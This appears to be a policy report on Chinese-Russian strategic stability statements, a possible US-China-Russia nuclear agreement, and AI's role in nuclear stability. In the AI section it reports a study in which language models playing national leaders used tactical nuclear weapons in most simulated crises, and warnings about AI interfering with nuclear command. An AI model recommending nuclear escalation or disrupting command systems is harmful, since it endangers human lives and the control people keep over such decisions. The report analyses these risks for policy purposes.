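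There is no public evidence of joint nuclear planning. In its 2024 nuclear doctrine, Russia names Belarus as a country it would defend with nuclear weapons but doesn't name China. But since December 2023, the US Congress has required the head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, to notify it if China and Russia have probably begun, or are likely to begin, militarily significant cooperation on nuclear or strategic capabilities. In March 2026 General Gregory Guillot, who commands the defence of North America, said that the two countries had no formal alliance, but that their view of the United States as a common threat could lead to "a wartime partnership".

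China has also distanced itself from Russian nuclear threats. In November 2022, Xi told the visiting German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that the world should oppose the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. The Chinese government repeated this in its paper on Ukraine three months later. If China shared Russia's nuclear doctrine, it would have had to defend those threats or at least stay silent about them.

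China and Russia cooperate closely on some subjects at the UN and differ on others. They have promoted the same draft treaty on space weapons since 2008. In May 2022 they vetoed new sanctions on North Korea, and in September 2025 they jointly proposed delaying the return of UN sanctions on Iran, though only four members of the Security Council voted for it. But China abstained when the General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in March 2022, and again when it condemned the annexations that October. In November 2024, China voted in the Assembly's disarmament committee for a scientific study of the effects of nuclear war, while Russia voted against it with Britain and France. They seem to find it easiest to vote together when they are resisting Western pressure and neither has to defend the other's use of force.

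The May 2026 summit showed similar limits. Putin arrived in Beijing four days after Xi's summit with Trump, hoping for a contract for Power of Siberia 2, a 2,600-kilometre pipeline that would double Russian gas exports to China, but left without one. Lozinskaya (2026), writing for the Asia Society, attributes the delay to disputes over price, financing and contract terms, and to Xi's reluctance to depend on Russian gas long-term. Just before Putin's visit, the Financial Times reported that Xi had told Trump that Putin might regret invading Ukraine. China's foreign ministry called the report fabricated.

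Analysts disagree about what China conceded on Ukraine in return for Russia's support over Taiwan. Lozinskaya notes that China stopped short of backing the Russian offensive. Bogusz and Rodkiewicz read China's support for Russia's "sovereignty and territorial integrity" as a thinly veiled endorsement of its annexations in Ukraine. The phrase doesn't specify which territory it covers, and China has not formally recognised the annexations, so Lozinskaya's more cautious reading seems safer. Bogusz and Rodkiewicz have a stronger case that China endorsed parts of Russia's military policy towards Europe more openly than before.

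### How well each reading fits

| Test | Evidence | Shared doctrine | Non-binding diplomacy | Separate self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed premises | Close agreement on American threats; much less on when to use nuclear weapons | Partly fits | Fits | Fits |
| Guidance for forces | No known change to either country's forces because of a joint text | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Joint planning | Road maps for exercises and patrols; no known war plans | Partly fits | Mostly fits | Fits poorly |
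| Costs accepted | Early-warning help; some risk of sanctions; no promise to fight | Partly fits | Partly fits | Fits poorly |

The case for a shared doctrine is weakest on whether the statements guide each country's forces. China's silo fields and Russia's new delivery systems both predate the 2025 statement, and each government explains them by its own needs. If the statements guided forces, the 2016 rule about minimum forces should have had some visible effect, but China's stockpile more than doubled after China signed it.

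The self-defence reading explains the complaints about missile defence well, but not why Chinese and Russian bombers would fly together towards Tokyo. Its supporters could reply that threatened states naturally help one another. That is true, but self-defence is then a motive for the partnership, and the two states could have that motive under either of the other readings.

The hardest test to judge is whether the two countries accept harm or risk for the sake of a shared doctrine. Western governments have sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying Russia, but China's trade with Russia is also profitable. According to ASPI, Russia has increased its transfers of military technology to China even though China has repeatedly stolen such technology. Both countries have therefore accepted real harm or risk, which is hard to explain if they merely coordinate their diplomacy. But they have done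 so as part of their wider partnership, and neither government has cited a joint statement on strategic stability as its reason.

Much of the disagreement among analysts comes from treating the partnership and the statements as one thing. Bogusz and Rodkiewicz mainly describe the partnership, which is close and has a growing military side. PISM describes the statements, and it is right that they commit the two governments to very little. In November 2026 Xi and Putin signed a declaration on strategic stability with Trump that omitted all their complaints, which would have been much harder if those complaints had been a doctrine their forces followed. The statements are best described as non-binding diplomacy, with genuine fears behind much of it.

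### What would change the judgement

The most important new evidence would be that one country regularly sends the other missile-warning data. American missiles fired at China from the Midwest would fly over the Arctic and eastern Russia, so Russian radars could detect them before Chinese radars could. If Chinese commanders relied on those radars to decide whether to launch their own missiles, China would be trusting Russia's data in a decision that could start a nuclear war. That would satisfy the test of joint planning and most of the test of costs.

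Sharing early-warning data would not be enough by itself to show a shared doctrine, because rivals can do it too. In June 2000, Putin and Clinton agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would exchange such data to prevent a war started by a false alarm. The centre never opened, but even if it had, it would not have made the two countries allies. The important difference is whether the data goes to a liaison office or directly into the other country's nuclear command system.

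Coordinated force planning would be harder to detect, but it might produce some evidence. Russia could let Chinese missile submarines shelter in the Sea of Okhotsk, or one country could give up a type of weapon because the other already had enough of it. Either might justify a notice from Strategic Command to Congress, though the public might not see the notice. A Russian nuclear doctrine that extended protection to China, or a Chinese statement defending a Russian nuclear threat, would be public immediately.

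A crisis would be the clearest test of whether the two countries share a doctrine. If Russia raised the alert level of its nuclear forces to support China during a confrontation over Taiwan, the lack of a written promise would matter much less. A negotiation could provide evidence against a shared doctrine. If Russia agreed to new limits with Washington without any restriction on the missile defences that worry China more than Russia, it would show that Russia had not given up much for China.

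## Which idea of stability could a three-way nuclear agreement use?

A nuclear agreement between the United States, China and Russia would probably have to use the narrow concept of strategic stability. All three can have second-strike capability at the same time, but they disagree about most of what the broad concept adds. Since May 2026, however, American officials have used the same much broader version of the term as China, and by early December the three governments had agreed only to hold a dialogue.

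### What governments have tried since 2020

In 2020 the Trump administration wanted a successor to New START that included China. Its arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, invited Chinese officials to join American and Russian negotiators in Vienna on 22 June, but they did not attend. About two weeks later Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, said China would join "the next day" if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level, but that this wasn't going to happen. China had roughly 320 warheads at the time. It now has about 620, far below the American stockpile of about 3,700. In February 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START for five years without China.

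On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on that sentence in 1985. The five also said they weren't targeting one another with nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't check this, and a government can reverse it in minutes. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin ordered a higher alert for Russia's nuclear forces.

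Xi, Putin and Trump repeated the sentence in Shenzhen in November 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the 2022 statement was stronger, because the five leaders also said they wanted progress towards a world without nuclear weapons.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same and took no steps to upset the nuclear balance. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but he had not accepted the offer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that included China. Russia then said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Neither country can easily confirm that the other is doing so, because their inspectors last visited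 each other's bases in early 2020.

China regretted the treaty's expiry and urged Washington to respond positively to Putin's offer. It praised the offer again in its May 2026 joint statement with Russia. The offer would have capped the number of American warheads ready for use without limiting China's.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty but failed to agree on a final document, as in 2015 and 2022. During the conference, Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, said the United States had given Russia and China "detailed proposals" on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

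### The US–China formula of May 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 and agreed to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Five days later Xi signed the joint statement with Putin that called Golden Dome a danger to strategic stability. Xi could use the same term with both presidents because the American and Chinese governments meant largely different things by it.

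Liu compares the Chinese and U.S. governments' accounts of their agreement in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*. The White House described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity" and wrote mostly about trade. It called two new boards, for trade and investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement and didn't mention Taiwan.

The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave a much longer explanation, quoted in full in Tracking People's Daily's *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*. Wang said the relationship should have cooperation as its "mainstay", competition within proper limits, manageable differences and a lasting peace. He added that, to prevent war, both sides must respect each other's political systems, core interests and right to development, and abide by the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, which deal largely with Taiwan.

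Neither account presents the formula as an agreement about nuclear weapons. Trump told reporters he had raised "denuclearization" and received a very positive response. Wang didn't mention nuclear arms control.

Chinese scholars openly widened the meaning of strategic stability. Shen Yi of Fudan University explained that the United States and the Soviet Union had kept strategic stability without trusting each other, through arrangements that stopped confrontation from becoming nuclear war. Shen argued that this model doesn't transfer directly to China and the United States, whose nuclear forces differ in size and whose economies depend on each other. In Shen's version, stability also requires the two countries to keep trade, technology and supply chains from breaking down. Wu Xinbo, also of Fudan, called the Cold War kind "negative" because it rested on fear, and said the new relationship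 would win China time and space to develop.

This resembles the political half of the 2016 definition, but Wang's explanation leaves out the rules on minimum forces and alliances that threaten other states. It covers more economic matters than the 2016 definition and less about military ones. An American tariff might violate it, but China could double its arsenal again without clearly doing so.

Nye argues in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference* that the formula prepares China to blame the United States for any future breakdown, whether over a tariff, an export control or an arms sale to Taiwan. Shen had already said that continued arms sales would create "serious strategic instability". But the formula is vague enough for both governments to use in this way. When they restated it in September, they based it on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree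 to build a constructive relationship of strategic stability* (2026)), so Washington could just as easily say that Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports violate "reciprocity".

Trump also linked Taiwan to wider bargaining. After the Beijing summit, he said he was holding back an arms package for the island, mostly air- and missile-defence interceptors, and called it "a very good negotiating chip".

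### Nuclear talks up to December 2026

The May formula did not lead to formal arms control negotiations, but American and Chinese officials began quiet talks. In September American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that the two sides were discussing China's growing arsenal and an American allegation that China had carried out a small nuclear explosion, equivalent to ten tons of TNT, in June 2020.

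Visits to its nuclear sites would be a real change for China. CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. It also reported that China had proposed visits to nuclear weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied this three days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

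P5 officials also met in New York in the week of 5 October, but none of the five governments has said what they discussed. That week, Yeaw repeated the testing allegation at a public event that several diplomats found "confrontational".

Chinese officials repeated their old condition. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said on 16 October that the United States must first meet its special responsibility for disarmament. The same day, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" should make drastic cuts, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Russia has the most warheads, but Li evidently meant the United States, since the ambassador then quoted the American national security strategy.

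On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump described China's condition differently. He told Fox News that when the Chinese are asked to stop building weapons, they ask whether the United States will give up 2,000 of its own (Arms Control Association). That would leave about 1,700 American warheads, more than two and a half times China's present number. If the figure is accurate and China meant it seriously, it now asks for much less than Fu did in 2020. Xi's published remarks at the summit also left out the demand for deep cuts before negotiations, but this omission is weak evidence of a change because his officials had repeated the demand a month earlier.

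Russia was the first to lower expectations after Shenzhen. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the next day that there were no grounds for expecting a formal dialogue, either between Russia and the United States or among all three countries, and that it would be rash to reduce stability to nuclear weapons (Kommersant (2026)). Although this resembles the 2016 complaint, Ryabkov's reason was the appearance of new kinds of weapons, which the narrow concept can cover if they threaten a country's ability to retaliate. On 25 November, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would continue work on the subjects discussed in Shenzhen, possibly including nuclear risks (Life.ru (2026)).

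### Must the causes of conflict come first?

In their 2025 statement, China and Russia put addressing the "root causes" of conflict and respecting core interests ahead of risk reduction, which is a serious obstacle to a three-way agreement.

China and Russia have both tied nuclear talks to wider political disputes. American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but in July 2024 China broke off further talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Russia has tied progress on nuclear risks to a change in American support for Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026). In June 2026 Ryabkov said Moscow had noticed American signals about two-way talks, but that a full dialogue would require the United States to change its policy towards Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026)). The United States used the same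 tactic when it ended its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

One reasonable argument for this order is that a crisis line could leave China worse off, because American commanders may order more patrols near China if the line makes those patrols less dangerous. Arrangements between hostile governments can also collapse when relations get worse, as New START's inspections did.

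But this idea of stability requires better political relations first, which is the hardest task, and Washington and Moscow have cooperated on nuclear arms during serious political disputes. In May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and two weeks later Brezhnev still received him in Moscow and signed the ABM Treaty. When Russia suspended New START in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, it said it would keep notifying the United States of missile launches under their 1988 agreement.

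Putin's offer of September 2025 is even harder to reconcile with the joint position. He made it only four months after the joint statement, while the war in Ukraine continued, and his condition concerned the nuclear balance. The rule about root causes therefore looks more like a bargaining position than a belief that limits are impossible while the conflict lasts. It could still block an agreement, since either government can cite it whenever it wants to leave.

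### Four possible designs

A three-way agreement can't give all three countries the kind of parity that American planners now worry about, which is having as many weapons as both rivals combined. Suppose the United States insists on at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on at least as many as the United States and China combined. Adding the two conditions shows that both can hold only if China has none.

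All three countries can have second-strike capability at the same time. Each can hide enough missiles in submarines or on mobile launchers to retaliate even if the other two attack it together. The narrow concept of stability, which rests on this capability, can therefore apply to three countries, as long as none of them insists on being able to destroy the others' forces.

The table compares four designs for an agreement.

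| Design | United States | China | Russia | What they could verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow core: avoiding nuclear war, launch notification, crisis lines | Gains warning of Chinese tests; gives up very little | Gains a lower risk of accidental war; gives up some secrecy | Gains a place in three-way talks; gives up almost nothing | Whether notice came before a launch |
| Offence–defence bargain | Gains a ceiling on China's growth; gives up a large Golden Dome | Gains more certain retaliation; gives up secrecy about its numbers | Gains limits on orbital interceptors; gives up some new weapons | Silos and fixed interceptor sites; ships and satellites only partly |
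| Separate bilateral tracks | Gains limits on Russia; gives up the demand to limit both rivals at once | Gains time outside numerical limits; gives up little at first | Gains parity with the United States; gives up room to add warheads | A great deal in Russia and the United States, little in China |
| Broad political settlement | Gains calmer relations if the settlement lasts; gives up freedom over alliances and arms sales | Gains American restraint over Taiwan; gives up pressure on its neighbours | Gains limits on NATO; gives up the use of force against its neighbours | Troops and bases, but not interference or intentions |

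### A narrow core

Launch notification is the easiest place to start because two of the three pairs of countries already do it. The United States and Russia notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and Russia and China do the same under their 2009 agreement, but the United States and China have no such arrangement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends that they negotiate one and improve their crisis communications.

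China's test of a submarine-launched missile in the Pacific in July 2026 showed why agreed rules on advance notice matter. In August the United States and several other countries complained that recent testing there had not followed standard practice on advance notice. They cited the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary launch-notification arrangement that China has not joined. A Chinese spokesperson called the complaint politically motivated and accused the countries of double standards (Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026)). A bilateral agreement would at least settle what notice China and the United States owe each other.

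The objection that this is too little is a good argument against another dialogue but a weaker one against a notification agreement, because it is clear whether a government has given notice before a launch. The Arms Control Association calls the Shenzhen promise of a dialogue "woefully insufficient" and notes that the P5 have held their own dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

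Crisis lines are less dependable. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An agreement could require each side to answer within a set time, but no one could enforce it. It would be most useful in a crisis that neither government wanted, because both would then have a reason to answer.

### A bargain over offence and defence

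An offence–defence bargain would deal with the arms race directly by limiting China's warheads and the United States' interceptors. The earlier formula shows why both countries might gain. Suppose China deployed all 620 of its warheads and a tenth of them, 62, survived an American attack. If the United States had 100 interceptors and used four to stop each warhead, it could stop 25, and 37 would arrive.

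With 300 interceptors, the United States could stop all of them. China would then need 1,120 warheads to get 37 through again. By giving up 200 interceptors, the United States would remove China's reason to build 500 more warheads.

The negotiators would have to count kill vehicles, the devices that hit the warhead, because each of the new American interceptors will carry several. Counting only interceptors would repeat the mistake of the 1972 Interim Agreement. The negotiators would also have to ban or tightly limit interceptors in orbit and on ships, which are easy to move and hard to tell from other satellites and missiles.

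American supporters of missile defence would object that the limit leaves the country exposed to North Korea. In the example, 100 kill vehicles could still engage 25 North Korean warheads, and the parties could raise the limit if that threat grew. Persuading China that the limits would last would be harder, because the United States left the ABM Treaty on six months' notice. A notice period of several years would help, since China could use the time to build more missiles or hide more of the ones it has.

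Russia would be less affected, because its arsenal can already overwhelm a few hundred interceptors. It would probably have to offer a concession of its own, such as limits on orbital weapons and its nuclear-powered cruise missile. The interceptors around Moscow would fit under a limit of 100, as they did under the ABM Treaty.

Trump's order for a shield against Russian and Chinese missiles makes such a bargain unlikely for now. The bargain could become more attractive if Congress paid for only a small system, because the president could then trade away interceptors the United States was not going to build.

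The Arms Control Association proposes a simpler first step, in which all five powers would freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to their existing missiles and bombers. China would object that a freeze preserves its inferiority, but a freeze would also restrain the United States and Russia. Since New START expired, they have been free to load stored warheads onto missiles they already have, and China has far smaller reserves. Satellites could show whether a country was building silos, but checking the number of warheads on each missile would require inspections.

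### Separate tracks

The United States could instead negotiate numerical limits with Russia while discussing risks and doctrine with China. This would suit each country's arsenal and its negotiators' experience. American and Russian inspectors know how to count each other's missiles, but American and Chinese officials have barely begun to discuss what to count.

In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) describes where the Chinese track could start. Chinese analysts consider a nuclear strategy aggressive if a country uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats or hopes to win a nuclear war, and they think American strategy meets both criteria. American strategists expect that China would threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a conventional war, despite its no-first-use pledge. Zhao sees little prospect of early arms control agreements and wants both governments to align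 their policies with their aim of preventing nuclear war. They could do some of this without a treaty, but each would have to trust the other not to reverse its policy.

Separate tracks are difficult because American planners consider the two arsenals together. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names American concern about China's build-up as one of the main reasons efforts to extend New START failed. Aiming two warheads at each of China's 350 or so new silos would take about 700 American warheads, almost half the 1,550 that New START allowed.

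Under the narrow concept, the United States can deter China without targeting every silo, but it would give up much of its ability to limit the damage from a Chinese attack, which American governments have been reluctant to do. A more practical option is a US–Russian treaty that allows both parties to reopen its limits if China's deployed forces pass an agreed size. The American warning of May 1972, which linked the future of the ABM Treaty to further limits on offensive arms, is a rough precedent. Such a clause would give China a reason to slow its buildup, but without Chinese data the parties might argue about whether China had reached the threshold.

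Separate tracks combined with three-way launch notification look like the most realistic option, because they don't require China to accept numerical limits immediately and Russia has already offered to keep the old ones. Russia might still refuse while the war in Ukraine continues, or demand that Britain and France join.

### A broad political settlement

A broad settlement would come closest to what China and Russia asked for in 2016. The three governments would agree on the future of Taiwan and Ukraine, on alliances and on staying out of each other's politics, and nuclear limits would follow. If it worked, it would reduce the danger of war far more than launch notification could.

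But Taiwan, Ukraine and American allies would suffer many of the harms without having agreed to them. Liu notes that the allies already worry that Washington and Beijing are deciding issues such as Taiwan and technology controls without consulting them. Some might respond by building their own nuclear weapons.

The best precedent for a broad settlement is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and 32 other European states accepted principles that included non-intervention and respect for borders. The signatories argued for years about whether criticising another country's human rights record was interference. They found it easier to check whether states kept a more modest promise in the same document to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance. Washington and Moscow had already agreed to limit their nuclear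 weapons three years before they accepted the political principles, when they signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement.

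## What do the statements imply for an agreement on AI?

China and Russia mention artificial intelligence in only one sentence of their three statements devoted to strategic stability, in the 2025 text. They don't connect it with nuclear weapons or propose limits on it. Most of what their idea of stability would mean for an agreement on AI is therefore inference. The narrow concept suggests rules for a few uses of AI near nuclear forces. Under the broad concept, an agreement would also cover chip exports and the race for a technological lead, which Washington has refused to discuss in its AI talks with Beijing.

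### What the texts contain

In the 2019 joint statement sent to the UN, Xi and Putin said that new technology with military uses could harm global strategic stability and change the "forms and methods of warfare". They wanted the UN to study the effects and consider "legal regulation". They didn't name AI or any other technology.

In the 2025 statement, China and Russia note "the need for further cooperation" on military AI (English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). They want to work on it bilaterally and in specialised forums, above all the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. That group deals with weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action, so submarine-hunting software and nuclear early warning are largely outside its work. It also decides by consensus, so any member can block a result.

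In November 2024, six months before that statement, Xi had agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and Putin left this out of their statement, even though it was about nuclear danger.

In the 2025 statement, the two governments also object to countries that use export controls to "technologically and economically contain" others. The objection comes in a paragraph about the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where they do not mention chips or AI.

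China and Russia had been more direct in their general statement of May 2024, which the United Nations circulated. In it they opposed attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development and "to block the global AI supply chain". They also criticised "small yard, high fence" barriers, using the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a limited set of technologies. In May 2026, according to the translation from Friends of Socialist China, they opposed the use of AI as a "geopolitical tool" for keeping a dominant position. They did not call these practices a threat to strategic stability in either text.

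China has linked AI to strategic stability on its own. In a 2021 position paper quoted in Lonergan (2026), *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, China warned that military AI could damage "global strategic balance and stability". It also mentioned miscalculation and conflict escalation, which are concerns of the narrow concept.

### Finding missiles and submarines

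AI could weaken a country's ability to retaliate if it helped an attacker find missiles that are now hard to find. It can already do some of this work, at least for missile sites that stay in one place. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri used image-recognition software to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. The software cut the search from 60 hours to 42 minutes and was about as accurate as human analysts.

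A missile truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can move 20 kilometres during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile. An attacker therefore has to keep tracking the truck after firing, and has to do this for nearly every truck at once. If a country has 60 such trucks and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, six survive on average. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying all 60. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each truck, the chance of destroying them all is only about 55 per cent.

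Submarines are even harder to find. A day after the last contact, one moving at ten kilometres an hour can be anywhere within about 180,000 square kilometres. AI may be better than older software at picking out a faint sound from the noise of the sea, but a sensor has to record the sound first. In 2025 Chinese engineers led by Meng Hao reported that, in a computer simulation, an AI-directed search left a submarine only about a 5 per cent chance of escape. No government has publicly demonstrated that it can track another country's missile submarines continuously.

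Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025 that AI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability soon, partly because countries under surveillance would adapt. That seems right for now, since the software used to find mobile missile launchers could also help the country that owns them plan less predictable routes and build better decoys.

Guiding interceptors is a similar case. AI might help a defender tell warheads from decoys, but only if the sensors detect some difference between them. The AI would also need realistic examples to learn from, and an opponent has good reason to hide its decoys until a war. A large improvement is plausible, but it is still conjecture.

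Speculation about a rival's capabilities can still drive an arms race, as it does with missile interceptors. Reassuring Chinese planners about AI would be harder, because satellite images show how many silos a country has but not whether its software can find submarines.

### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command involves more than the order to launch. Officers have to detect an attack, decide whether the warning is real, prepare options for their leaders and pass on orders. AI could be used at each of these steps. A president might still make the final decision but depend on software for all the information behind it.

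False warnings of nuclear attack were a danger before AI. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five approaching American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Sunlight on clouds had set it off. An AI system would have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, and officers might be slower to doubt it after seeing it be right for years. But software that compared several kinds of sensor could catch some false alarms. It is not known which effect would be larger.

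In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three commercial language models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them. This result is a good reason not to let such a model recommend a nuclear strike, but it is weak evidence about how a real crisis would go, since the models were playing a game and no government is known to have given a model this role.

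Perry World House observes that governments have readily disavowed algorithms that launch nuclear weapons on their own but have made no formal commitments to renounce them. It argues that the military effects of AI depend more on how organisations use it than on any single model. A promise not to let AI make the launch decision would therefore leave much of the risk in place.

AI could also disrupt nuclear command from outside. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts whose dialogue helps inform official discussions. They said that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports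 that the experts proposed putting nuclear systems off limits, keeping humans in control of serious cyberattacks, and setting up a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI. The scenario is hypothetical, but the proposals would be worth having for ordinary cyberattacks too.

### What governments have agreed and refused

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan quotes their understanding. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) calls this helpful, mainly because it showed that major powers could agree on the subject. The understanding is a short political promise without definitions or inspections, and Russia is not part of it.

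A year later, on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly went further. According to the UN's report, it adopted a resolution demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against and China abstained. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

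A nuclear power could support human control over nuclear launches and still vote against this resolution. The United States, Britain and France all voted no, though they had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in all actions critical to nuclear use. The resolution covers far more than the launch decision. In its opening lines, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence could reject the text for that reason.

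The United States and Russia also opposed a milder resolution to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI. The Assembly passed it by 167 to 5, with five abstentions; China neither opposed it nor abstained. The American delegation feared a "global governance regime" with central control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia's vote is hard to reconcile with its 2019 request for the UN to study new military technology. It fits better with the 2025 preference for the expert group on autonomous weapons, where Russia can block any decision.

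The United States and China have made more progress bilaterally. At their May 2026 summit, Trump and Xi adopted their formula on strategic stability and also agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment from the talks. Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue.

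China accepted the dialogue anyway. When Xi visited Washington that week, the two governments agreed on further talks in November and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both sides announced the agreement (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. In its own account, the Chinese government added that AI "must be kept under human control", which is much broader than the 2024 statement.

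The United States and China have still settled few details of their AI dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. In November, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, but they made no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)). By mid-November the next round of talks had not taken place, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

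Russia is absent from all this. Russia matters less in AI than in nuclear weapons, and after the May summit with China it hoped to run its flagship AI model on Chinese chips, according to the Asia Society. Washington and Beijing can exchange advice on testing advanced models without Moscow. But an agreement on AI in nuclear command would have a large gap if it left out Russia, which has the most warheads.

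### Two concepts, two agreements

Under the narrow concept, negotiators would ask whether a use of AI gives anyone a reason to strike first or build more weapons. An agreement could have three rules:

- A human must authorise every use of nuclear weapons, and at least one warning system that doesn't depend on AI must confirm an attack.
- No state may use AI to interfere with another's nuclear command networks.
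- Each state must quickly report an AI incident that another could mistake for an attack.

Nobody could fully verify the first two rules. Foreign inspectors won't get access to a country's nuclear command software, and they might not understand it if they did. But each government has its own reason to obey the first rule, because a false alarm could start a war that destroys it too. The second is harder to trust, since a government may want the option of disabling an enemy's missiles before they are launched.

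A ban on using AI to find submarines would be less practical. Navies use the same sensors and software to find submarines that carry no nuclear weapons, and none would give that up. The narrow concept of strategic stability shows why this use of AI is dangerous but doesn't include a remedy.

The 2016 definition would lead to a much longer agenda. Under its rule about respecting every state's legitimate interests, China could call American chip controls destabilising. It could say the same of Pax Silica, a group of countries that the United States assembled in December 2025 to secure supplies for AI. However, Pax Silica is not a military alliance, and the definition would have to be stretched to cover it.

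Pursuing a decisive lead in AI would also break the rule. Lonergan reports that Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", and China and Russia could accuse American officials who expect AI to bring military dominance of seeking "absolute strategic security", as they did over missile defence in 2025. But China's latest five-year plan also calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. If each side's perception decides what is threatening, the United States and China are both breaking the rule.

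| Issue | In the joint texts | Narrow concept | Broad concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | No rule | Central | Included |
| AI that finds missiles and submarines | No rule | Central, but hard to limit | Included |
| Autonomous weapons | Cooperation in the UN expert group | Included if they threaten nuclear forces | Included if others feel threatened |
| Chip export controls | General objections to technological containment; AI supply chains in 2024 | Usually excluded | Included by inference |
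| Allied computing projects | No rule | Usually excluded | Included by inference |
| A decisive AI lead | Objection in 2026 to AI as a tool of dominance | Included if it threatens retaliation | Included by inference |

Chips can sometimes fall under the narrow concept. If American computing power led to software that could locate most of China's missiles, chips would affect China's second-strike capability. But engineers would first have to turn chips into better models, the models into working military systems, and those systems into reliable tracking of hundreds of targets. A country that asked for limits on chips under the narrow concept should have to explain each of these steps.

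China's conduct in September is evidence that it doesn't insist on the broad agenda. It agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel even though the United States kept chips out of the talks. But the deal required almost no concessions from Beijing. If Washington asked for limits on Chinese AI, Beijing would very probably raise chip controls again as a condition.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

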